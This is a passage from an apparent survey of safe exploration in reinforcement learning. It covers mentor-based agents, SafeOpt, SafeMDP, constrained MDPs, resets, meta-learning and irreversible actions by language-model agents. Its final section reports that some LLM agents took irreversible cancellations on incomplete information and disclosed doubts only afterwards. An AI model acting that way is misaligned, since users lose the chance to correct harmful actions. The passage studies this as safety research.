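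The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by recording what the robot would have earned after tails. With those amounts included, the comparison is the same after the toss as before, so the robot keeps to its plan. Without a correction like this, Good's theorem would not apply, and free information could leave a worst-case agent worse off.

An agent that plans for the worst case gives up reward wherever the danger it fears is absent, as the trap experiment showed. It also has little reason to find out whether the danger is real.

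### Handing exploration to a mentor

A mentor can supply the missing information. In the irreversible example with p = 0.2, suppose a mentor knows whether the untested option is good, and the agent lets the mentor choose the first action. If the mentor takes the option, the agent keeps taking it. Otherwise, the agent stays with the safe one. This is worth 6, the same as if the agent had known from the start whether the option was good.

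Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose as an alternative to asymptotically optimal explorers, never explores by itself. It has a prior over environments and a separate prior over the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it does the following:

1. It calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor took control for one step, two steps, three steps and so on. It measures learning by *information gain*, which is how far its beliefs would move from where they are now.
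2. It turns these amounts into a probability of asking.
3. With that probability, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.
4. It updates its beliefs about the environment from the result. It updates its beliefs about the mentor only if the mentor acted.

Let I(m, k) be the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, from m steps under the mentor. The probability of asking is

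Σ over m ≥ 1, Σ over k from 0 to m − 1, of [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min{1, (η/m) I(m, k)},

where η sets how readily the agent asks. The weights add up to 1, so the total can never exceed 1. The sum over k includes recent steps so that a demonstration that looked worthwhile at its start has a fair chance of running to its end.

Information gain shrinks as the agent learns. If the agent starts with a uniform prior over an arm's chance of giving a reward, the first pull gives an expected 0.28 bits of information, but a pull after a hundred others gives only about 0.007 bits.

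Mentee's questions become rare because there is only a finite amount to learn. If the probability of asking kept returning to some fixed level, the agent would complete informative demonstrations again and again and gain infinite information, which is impossible because its prior has finite entropy. Once the agent has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what both the mentor's policy and its own would earn. If the mentor's policy were consistently better, the agent would notice and follow it instead. Under ordinary discounting, the agent's value therefore at least matches the mentor's in the limit.

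Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on the grid where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all fell into traps. The grid has 100 squares, and each reward source is at least five moves from the start and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the other three agents and its mentor, and it asked the mentor on about 7% of steps. It was slow to collect rewards, partly because the mentor kept leading it away from them.

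### What Mentee fails to infer

Mentee doesn't treat the mentor's choices as evidence about the environment, because its beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment. Only the results of actions change what it believes about the environment.

This can be fatal. Suppose Mentee gives the untested option a 60% chance of being good, but the option is bad and failure is permanent. A mentor who knows this takes the safe option every time. Mentee learns that the mentor always does so, but still gives the untested option a 60% chance of being good because nobody has tried it. As soon as Mentee acts for itself, it tries the option and fails permanently. The theorem about matching the mentor still holds because, like asymptotic optimality, it doesn't account for what the agent has already lost.

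Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is safe only when exploring, and that it might destroy itself while pursuing reward. Their experiment tested this only mildly, because Mentee's prior slightly overestimated how common traps were. Pessimism reduces the danger. Cohen and Hutter prove that as β approaches 1, so does the probability that their agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, as long as a program can recognize such actions within the same limits.

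In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can learn from what its mentor avoids. Each of the agent's hypotheses combines an environment with a policy for the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The agent chooses actions by Thompson sampling. Before taking an action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. If so, the action is safe. If not, the advisor acts instead. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability becomes very small.

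In the irreversible example with ε = 0.1, an advisor would take a good option more than a tenth of the time and would never take a bad one. Each time the advisor takes the safe option, the odds that the untested one is good fall by at least a tenth. After 22 such choices, the odds are less than a tenth of their original value. If the advisor takes the untested option once, the agent knows it is good.

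Kosoy compares the agent with the optimal policy rather than the advisor, and still proves sublinear regret. If the planning horizon grows 10,000-fold, the regret bound grows 1,000-fold and the number of delegations about tenfold. The proof requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. Even ignoring the other factors, with 100 hypotheses the horizon has to exceed a trillion steps before the bound drops below the total reward available. Plaut and colleagues also object that an agent with finitely many states can eventually ask about every one of them, whereas real situations never repeat exactly.

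### Asking when no situation repeats

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a new situation at every step and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff of an action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe on that step, assuming none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life people see only whether a disaster occurred, not how likely it was.

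Small risks compound when payoffs are multiplied across steps. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 on every step has an average only 0.001 below perfect, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require that, as the number of steps T grows, the *total* regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should both approach zero.

They prove that this is impossible in general. Their construction divides the possible situations into many sections, each with one perfectly safe action and one slightly dangerous one, so that asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. If the agent asks too rarely, it has to guess in most sections. For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections and guesses wrong about 450,000 times. The average risk per wrong guess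 can be as low as 1 in 40,000, but together these guesses leave the agent with a survival chance of about 0.001%, while the mentor would have been certain to survive.

The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. One is *learnability*, which requires the agent to know a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. Simplicity is usually measured by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of two actions. The policies "climb any staircase less steep than some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy climbs the steeper of two staircases and refuses the other. For classes like this, the situations must also be spread out, not concentrated on points an adversary picked. This requirement is unnecessary if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure, but that dimension is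 infinite for the staircase policies.

The other assumption is *local generalisation*. If x and x′ are two situations, using the mentor's action for x′ in x changes the payoff by at most

L × (distance between x and x′).

For instance, if the mentor has climbed a staircase with a slope of 30 degrees, climbing one with a slope of 31 degrees can add only limited risk.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in the class, mostly follows policies with high weights, and sometimes asks the mentor at random to check them. It also asks when it is considering an action but has never seen the mentor take that action in a situation close enough to the current one. The random checks keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance rule keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. Together they bring total regret towards zero.

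In 2025, Plaut and colleagues published a version that asks the mentor less often. The table shows the main factor in the guarantees after a million steps when a situation has n measured features, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Features n | Share of steps with a question, 2024 | Regret, 2024 | Share of steps with a question, 2025 | Regret, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.03 |
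| 2 | 25% | 0.06 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 53% | 0.53 |

With ten features, far fewer than the many thousands in a camera image, the guarantees allow the agent to question the mentor on more than half of all steps and still provide little assurance of safety.

### Earning reward as well as surviving

The main result of the 2025 paper concerns an agent that must also earn reward in an MDP with infinitely many states, permanent mistakes and no resets. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then act separately. If the agent enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, all the reward it loses from then on counts as regret. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question still approach zero. They believe this may be the first such proof for an unlimited environment without resets.

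The proof relies on the agent never seeing the payoffs. Its behaviour cannot depend on them, so the guarantee holds simultaneously for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states, and use the guarantee to bound how much reward the agent loses by ending up in different states from the mentor.

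They defend local generalisation with the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the two spots should place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description or the value of L, but it needs to measure how far its current situation is from a familiar one.

That measurement can fail in the same way as a prior that generalizes wrongly. If a robot's measure of distance depends only on the height and slope of a staircase, its first iron staircase looks like familiar wooden ones. The robot then climbs without asking, although the mentor might have stopped it.

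### How good the mentor has to be

An agent that asks for help is still exposed to the mentor's mistakes. Suppose an agent asks on 100,000 out of a million steps, and each action the mentor chooses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Even if the agent never errs, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 37%. Its regret would still be low, because the mentor acting alone on all million steps would almost certainly have caused one. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better to avoid the application.

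The mentor's ordinary record may also be misleading, because the agent asks mostly in unfamiliar situations, which may be new to the mentor too. In the irreversible example with p = 0.2, suppose the mentor misjudges the option with probability e, whether it is good or bad. Letting the mentor choose the first action and then copying it has an expected value of 6 − 5e, which is less than the safe option's 5 if e is above 0.2. If the mentor only gives advice and the agent knows e, the agent can ignore advice that is too unreliable, so its expected value is never below 5.

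A mentor who would never cause a particular disaster may still fail to notice when someone else is about to cause it. Cohen and Hutter give this as a weakness of methods that rely on a person to step in, because a long, complicated sequence of actions can be dangerous without looking dangerous. Their own agent needs only a mentor who would not carry out such a sequence. Cohen and colleagues agree that if the mentor could recognize dangerous actions, blocking them individually would be better, because it would interfere less with the agent.

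Mentors must also be available. Liaw and Plaut note that a human supervisor for every system may become impractical as systems multiply, and that an agent may have to stay safe until help arrives. Their agent can abstain instead of asking. It starts with a policy that earns a positive reward in one familiar situation. Acting close to that situation can lose only a limited amount, because the reward falls by at most L per unit of distance.

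Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation and abstains everywhere outside it. Inside the region, it acts unless its data already show that acting is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead. If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the regret per round approaches zero, though the guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of features grows.

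This fails if every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose L = 1, there are 1,000 rounds, and every situation is at a distance of 1,000. Acting might then earn 1 each time or lose 999. Abstaining throughout could miss 1,000, about as much as a single wrong action would lose, so the agent faces much the same choice as in the heaven-and-hell pair. The model also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is not true of a car in fast traffic or a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

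## Safe exploration methods in reinforcement learning

An agent may have no mentor to ask, and doing nothing may be unsafe. Reinforcement learning researchers have therefore tried to build caution into exploration. All their methods need some advance knowledge of the danger, such as a rough map, a limit on how fast conditions can get worse, or a policy that is already safe.

### Safe exploration as low-regret learning

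One could argue that safe exploration is already part of the general problem of finding low-regret algorithms. If a catastrophe is far worse than anything else the agent can lose, it accounts for most of the agent's regret. Any algorithm with low regret then has to avoid catastrophes while still learning what it needs for later.

An agent with a correct prior minimizes average regret by maximizing average reward, as the Bayes-optimal policy does, because it cannot influence what an informed agent would earn. In the irreversible example with p = 0.2, the average regret is 1 for staying with the safe option and 4 for trying the other one.

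The argument is much weaker without a trustworthy prior, because of cases like the heaven-and-hell problem. Liaw and Plaut classify safe-exploration methods by the assumption each adds to rule out such cases. Requiring low regret does not determine which assumption the designer should make.

An agent can also cause catastrophes and still have low regret per step if it runs for long enough. Suppose each catastrophe reduces the total reward by 1,000, the agent runs for a million steps, and someone repairs the damage every time. Ten catastrophes during learning then add only 0.01 to the regret per step. The owner of a fleet of cheap robots might accept that, but people living near a chemical plant would not. Regret is also calculated from the reward, so it misses any harm the reward leaves out. Many researchers therefore state the safety requirement separately from the reward.

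### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only where it can probably return to its starting state. They call a policy δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, it can switch to a return policy that brings it back with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

The agent must have a single return policy that works often enough, because a way back does not help an agent that cannot find it. Suppose a robot enters a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and has no idea which is which. A way back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of taking it.

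Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check. The agent first computes the best return policy and a lower bound on its chance of success from each state. It then picks the most exploratory policy whose average lower bound is at least δ, and replans after every step.

In one of their small grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. One move would leave the agent unable to return if an unseen square had one particular height out of the five, so the move is safe with probability 0.8. The stricter condition doubles the estimated risk here, from 20% to 40%, and makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

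Their main test simulated a Mars rover on two square kilometres of real terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Its prior came from satellite measurements of the same area, and it could also see some distance ahead. The table shows how much each run reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of a way back | Reduction in uncertainty |
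|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A requirement of 100% made exploration impossible. The result depends on a good prior and on the rover's ability to see danger from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that an agent must be able to learn about a place before going there.

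A fixed safety level does not depend on what the agent stands to gain or lose. In the irreversible example, an agent with δ = 0.98 refuses the untested option unless it is at least 98% sure that the option is good, even though trying it is Bayes-optimal when that probability is above 50%. The same agent would accept a 2% risk of permanent failure for an extra reward of 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.99, it should accept only a tenth of that risk.

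Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that methods of this kind for small, discrete environments keep the agent safe but become computationally hard in larger ones. Some newer methods replan over a short horizon at every step, which lets the agent keep a return path open without listing all the safe states. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) also assumes a limit on how quickly the danger can change from place to place, which lets the agent certify a larger area as safe to enter and leave.

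### Growing a set of safe choices

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm based on such a limit. SafeOpt looks for the best setting, such as the strength of a medical treatment, without trying any whose result falls below a safety threshold h. The designer supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that the result can change per unit of distance between settings.

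SafeOpt models the unknown results with a Gaussian process, which gives every setting an estimate and an error range. If a setting x is already in the safe set and ℓ is the lower end of its range, another setting x′ joins the set when

ℓ − L × (distance between x and x′) ≥ h.

Within the safe set, the algorithm tries the most uncertain setting that could either be the best one or help to enlarge the set.

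Suppose a robot has to find the steepest ramp it can climb. On a 10° ramp, it measures 30% of its grip in reserve, accurate to within 2 percentage points, so the true reserve is at least 28%. The designer wants it to keep at least 10% in reserve and assumes that each extra degree uses up at most 2 points. On a ramp d degrees steeper, the reserve is then at least (28 − 2d)%, which is at least 10% when d is at most 9, so the robot may try any ramp up to 19°.

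The reserve the robot measures at 19° determines how far it may go next. If the reserve really falls by 2 points per degree and the robot measures it exactly, the reading is 12%. The robot has to allow for an error of 2 points, so it stops at 19°, one degree short of the true limit. If the reserve falls by only 1 point per degree, the robot measures 21% and may go on to 23.5°, then to 25.75°, and so on towards 28°.

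Suppose the reserve falls by 2 points per degree but the designer assumed a different figure. The table shows the steepest ramp the rule allows after the first measurement.

| Assumed L, points per degree | Steepest ramp allowed | True reserve on that ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.5° | 21% |
| 2 | 19° | 12% |
| 1.5 | 22° | 6% |
| 1 | 28° | −6% |

With L = 1.5, the robot breaks the safety rule but stays on the ramp. With L = 1, it tries a ramp that requires more grip than the robot has, and slides off. If it had tried 15° first, it would have measured a 10-point drop in the reserve over 5 degrees, which is faster than L = 1 allows, even with measurement error. But the rule does not require a small first step, and SafeOpt tends to choose uncertain settings, which are usually far from those it has already measured.

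An L that is too large keeps the algorithm safe but makes it useless. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), the worst-case constant a designer can derive in advance is typically so large that the safe set can barely grow. Even with the right constant, SafeOpt finds only the best setting it can reach by safe steps, so it will never discover a better one on the far side of a dangerous region.

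Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on randomly generated functions and two sets of real data. The first contained film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. The second came from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, where a bad setting is often painful. SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe choice on the film data and explored much of the reachable set on the spinal data. An ordinary optimistic algorithm soon chose options below the threshold on both. For example, the fourth film it recommended to one user was one that user had rated below the threshold.

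### Safe sets on the move

In SafeOpt's problem, the agent can pick any setting at any time, but a rover has to drive to each new place and may not be able to leave. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) address this with SafeMDP, an algorithm that enters a state only if the state is safe and the agent can both reach it and return from it through safe states. The designer has to know where each action leads, so the only uncertainty is about which states are safe.

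In a simulation, a rover had to explore 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain with a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements without an unsafe move. A version that respected the slope limit but did not check whether the rover could return soon got stuck, and one that checked for a way back but ignored slopes drove over the crater's edge.

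The safety guarantee in SafeMDP's theorem applies to the whole run, but the error ranges it requires would have made the rover's exploration very cautious. In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower ranges that aim to keep each step safe, and they note that Moldovan and Abbeel did the same. An agent that took a permitted 2% risk of failure on each of 100 independent occasions would have only a 13% chance of avoiding failure on all of them.

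Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured the effects of such shortcuts. They report that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they know of replaces the theorem's error range with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations either side of the estimate. The proper range depends on the function's *RKHS norm*, a measure of how complicated the function is. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function, with a Lipschitz constant about 10% above the true one. When they used the proper formula, they allowed a failure probability of 1%.

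| How the algorithm set its error range | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Proper formula, true norm | 0 |
| Proper formula, a quarter of the true norm | 1,338 |
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |

L was large enough, so these failures came from ℓ, the other number in the safe-set rule. In the ramp example, they correspond to a robot that overestimates its measurement's accuracy. The exact failure rates apply only to this function, but the experiment was a mild test that was not designed to trick the algorithm.

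Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive the norm from what a designer would realistically know in practice. For safety, their own version of SafeOpt uses only L and a limit on the measurement error, as in the ramp example. If both values are correct, the algorithm never makes an unsafe trial. They also explain that a designer cannot simply estimate L along the way, because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

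This line of work has had successes, including controllers for physical robots. But Wendl and colleagues (2026) write that it is limited to a few parameters and usually does not account for how one action affects the next state.

### Constrained decision processes

Most recent work uses *constrained Markov decision processes*, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. In safe exploration, the agent must stay within this budget even while it is still learning about the environment.

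SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, starts from a prior policy that is safe but earns little reward. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a high estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then returning to the prior policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the prior policy. For example, with a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.4, the agent takes the action only if the high estimate is below 0.6.

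The agent plans with a model learned from its own data. In this model, an episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the final reward is a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely earn more without one. A bonus for uncertain situations leads it to gather data that later lets it explore further. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode and its regret per episode approaches zero.

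In five simulated tasks where the training environment differed from the test environment, SOOPER stayed within the limits throughout. It achieved at least about as much reward as any other method that also stayed within them. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it ended with roughly twice the reward of its prior policy without exceeding the cost limit.

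The proof requires the designer to supply in advance the safe policy, the Lipschitz constants of the environment, its rewards and its costs, and a bound on the RKHS norm, the same quantity that caused trouble for SafeOpt. In the experiments, an ensemble of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process, and the disagreement between the networks serves as the error range. This worked well on these tasks, but the theorem does not cover it.

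A limit on expected cost is also poor protection against rare disasters. Suppose a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode. An agent that crashes in 1% of episodes stays within the budget, yet it is almost certain to crash at least once in 1,000 episodes. Tests can easily miss such risks. Wendl and colleagues normally estimated costs from batches of 128 runs, and a one-in-a-thousand accident has an 88% chance of not appearing in a batch of that size. They describe limiting the probability of reaching particular states as an open problem.

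*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) sets a limit for each step, so the agent cannot make up for a dangerous step with several safe ones. It assumes only that a safe policy exists, not that the designer knows one. In exchange, it lets the agent break the limits while exploring, as long as the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the total grew like the square root of the number of episodes, 10,000 episodes could include 100 units of excess. That may be acceptable if a motor runs a little too hot, but not if a single violation would destroy the robot.

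*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows no violations, even when the costs are unknown, but its agent needs a safe policy from the start. The agent follows only this policy until it has estimated the costs, then switches to other policies that its estimates show to be safe.

Liaw and Plaut observe that zero-violation methods which rely on a known safe fallback generally also assume that a single step can exceed the limit only by a bounded amount and that the designer knows how much slack the fallback leaves. To see why these assumptions matter, suppose the limit is an average cost of 1, the fallback costs 0.6, and an unknown action costs at most 10. The agent can take the unknown action 4% of the time and stay within the limit whatever happens. If the action could cost 1,000, that share would drop to 0.04%, and if its cost were unbounded, the agent could never take it.

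### Simulators and resets

Much of reinforcement learning avoids these difficulties by training agents in simulators and resettable episodes, where failure is cheap.

A failure at step 50 of a 100-step episode loses at most 50 steps of reward. In a deployment of 10,000 steps without resets, a failure at step 50 loses 9,950. If the agent was earning 0.5 per step, the loss rises from 25 to 4,975.

Resets also change which trials are worth making. Suppose the agent has N episodes of 100 steps in the same environment, future rewards count in full, and a bad trial ruins the rest of the episode. If the untested option is good, the agent gains 50 in every episode. If it is bad, the agent loses 50 once, because the reset ends the damage, and then avoids the option. The trial threshold is therefore 1/(N + 1), or 1/11 for ten episodes, which matches the recoverable example at a discount factor of 0.9.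 With a single episode, the threshold is 1/2, the same as for permanent failure.

An agent trained with resets can learn behavior that is catastrophic without them. For example, a safe option might pay 0.5 per step, while a risky one pays 0.6 but has a 2% chance of permanent failure each time. In a 100-step episode, the best policy is to choose the risky option only in the last ten steps, when there is little reward left to lose. The agent then fails in about 18% of episodes, which hardly matters because a reset follows anyway. If the designer deploys this agent for 10,000 steps without resets and it still acts as if every hundredth step were the last, it will choose the risky option ten times in every hundred steps and fail, on average, after about 500 steps.

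Even algorithms designed for safety often rely on resets. Wendl and colleagues mention an earlier method that needs someone to reset the system by hand at every step, and another that assumes an emergency stop can freeze time in any state. SOOPER itself starts each episode from a new state. Wendl and colleagues call learning from one long run without resets a crucial unsolved problem, though a mentor-based proof by Plaut and colleagues covers one version of it.

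A simulator can supply the safe policy that a real system starts with, as it did for the race car. The designer then needs a limit on how far the simulator may differ from reality, because a simulated robot learns only about dangers that someone put into the simulation. The robot can fall down simulated stairs many times without being damaged, but if none of those stairs are icy, learning to handle them doesn't show that it would be safe on ice.

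### Meta-learned agents and the prior in their training tasks

Simulators also let researchers train one agent on many tasks so that it learns how to explore a new one. In this approach, known as *meta-learning*, each training task is drawn at random from a collection. The agent, usually a neural network with a memory, does not know which task it faces and has to find out by acting. Training adjusts the network to raise its average total reward over the collection.

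The training tasks play the part of the lottery in the calibration argument. Let w(ν) be the share of training tasks with environment ν, and V(π, ν) the value of policy π in ν. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

where π may depend on everything the agent has seen so far in the current task. An exact Bayesian agent with prior w maximizes the same sum. If training works well, the network behaves approximately like that agent, although nobody gave it a prior and it never explicitly applies Bayes' rule. Its memory does the work of the posterior, and the mix of training tasks acts as its prior.

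The designer therefore chooses the agent's attitude to danger by choosing the tasks. Suppose the untested option is good in 20% of tasks, the discount factor is 0.9, and failure is permanent in a share s of all tasks, independently of whether the option is good. The agent cannot tell in advance which kind of task it faces. A trial is then worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (1 − s) × 4.5 = 5.6 − 3.6s,

which exceeds the safe option's 5 only if s is below 1/6. An agent trained with no permanent failures learns to make the trial. If failure turns out to be permanent in deployment, it averages 2 instead of 5. If permanent failure brings −10 per step instead of 0, the agent should stop making the trial once about 0.7% of tasks contain the trap.

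A designer who is unsure about the danger can deliberately include too many traps in the training tasks. But if the true share is 1% and 20% of the training tasks contain the trap with zero reward, the agent stays with the safe option and gives up about 0.56 per task.

Training may miss rare dangers by chance. If a trap occurs in one task in 10,000, a training run of 10,000 tasks has a 37% chance of never including it. The trap is then missing from the network's prior, and nothing in its training determines whether it will react sensibly to the warning signs.

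### Irreversible actions by language-model agents

Language-model agents, which use tools such as email or a booking system to carry out tasks, can cause permanent failures in ordinary office work. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts them with chatbots, whose wrong answers a user can notice and discard before anything changes. An agent may have already acted on its wrong answer. An early irreversible action can also limit later corrections, so its harm includes all its later consequences.

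*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has done to the world. A program can always restore the agent's earlier knowledge by deleting part of its context, but whether it can restore the world depends on the action. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Some can be undone exactly, and others have no remedy or only an impractical one. This last group includes failures that are permanent only in practice, such as the very slow recoveries discussed earlier.

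How sure an agent should be before acting without asking depends on whether it can undo a mistake. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a booking, and the agent is 90% sure it has found the right one. Cancelling the right booking without asking gains 1, because it saves the user an interruption. Cancelling the wrong one loses 4 if the agent can undo it and 100 if it cannot. The trial threshold, the probability of being right above which the agent should act without asking, is 4/5 if the cancellation can be undone and 100/101 if it cannot. At 90%, the agent should therefore go ahead if it can undo the cancellation and ask first if it cannot.

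Few studies have measured whether agents take reversibility into account. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested whether agents act when their tools have shown them only some of the relevant information. The experimenters repeated some of the tests on 13 agents, replacing the irreversible action with a reversible one. In one condition, four of the agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another, where the tool's documentation mentioned that it cut off results, three acted 29 to 38 points more often. Some agents therefore take reversibility into account, but only a minority showed shifts this large.

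Telling the user about a doubt is most useful when the user can still reverse the action. Yet in a third condition, where the action was reversible, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about a doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. When the action was irreversible, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned in 63% of the runs in which it acted that there had been another match, but only after the cancellation had gone through, when the user could no longer change the outcome. Some agents also asked the user questions when the evidence was already conclusive, and still acted at their usual rate when the tool hid part of the results.

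An agent can often learn about an action by checking before it acts, without having to try it. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo et al., 2026) presents a procedure called BlackSwan that uses such checks. Before any action that changes something, the agent predicts the intended effect, thinks of specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests them against what it has already seen or by taking actions that only read information. It goes ahead only if the tests rule out every suspected problem.

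On difficult tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, this procedure raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the best alternative when the model reasoned at length before answering, and by 25.2 points when it did not. These figures count completed tasks, so they do not show how much permanent harm the checks prevent. The procedure also tests only the suspicions that the model comes up with, so, like a prior that leaves out a catastrophe, it offers no protection against dangers the model never considers.
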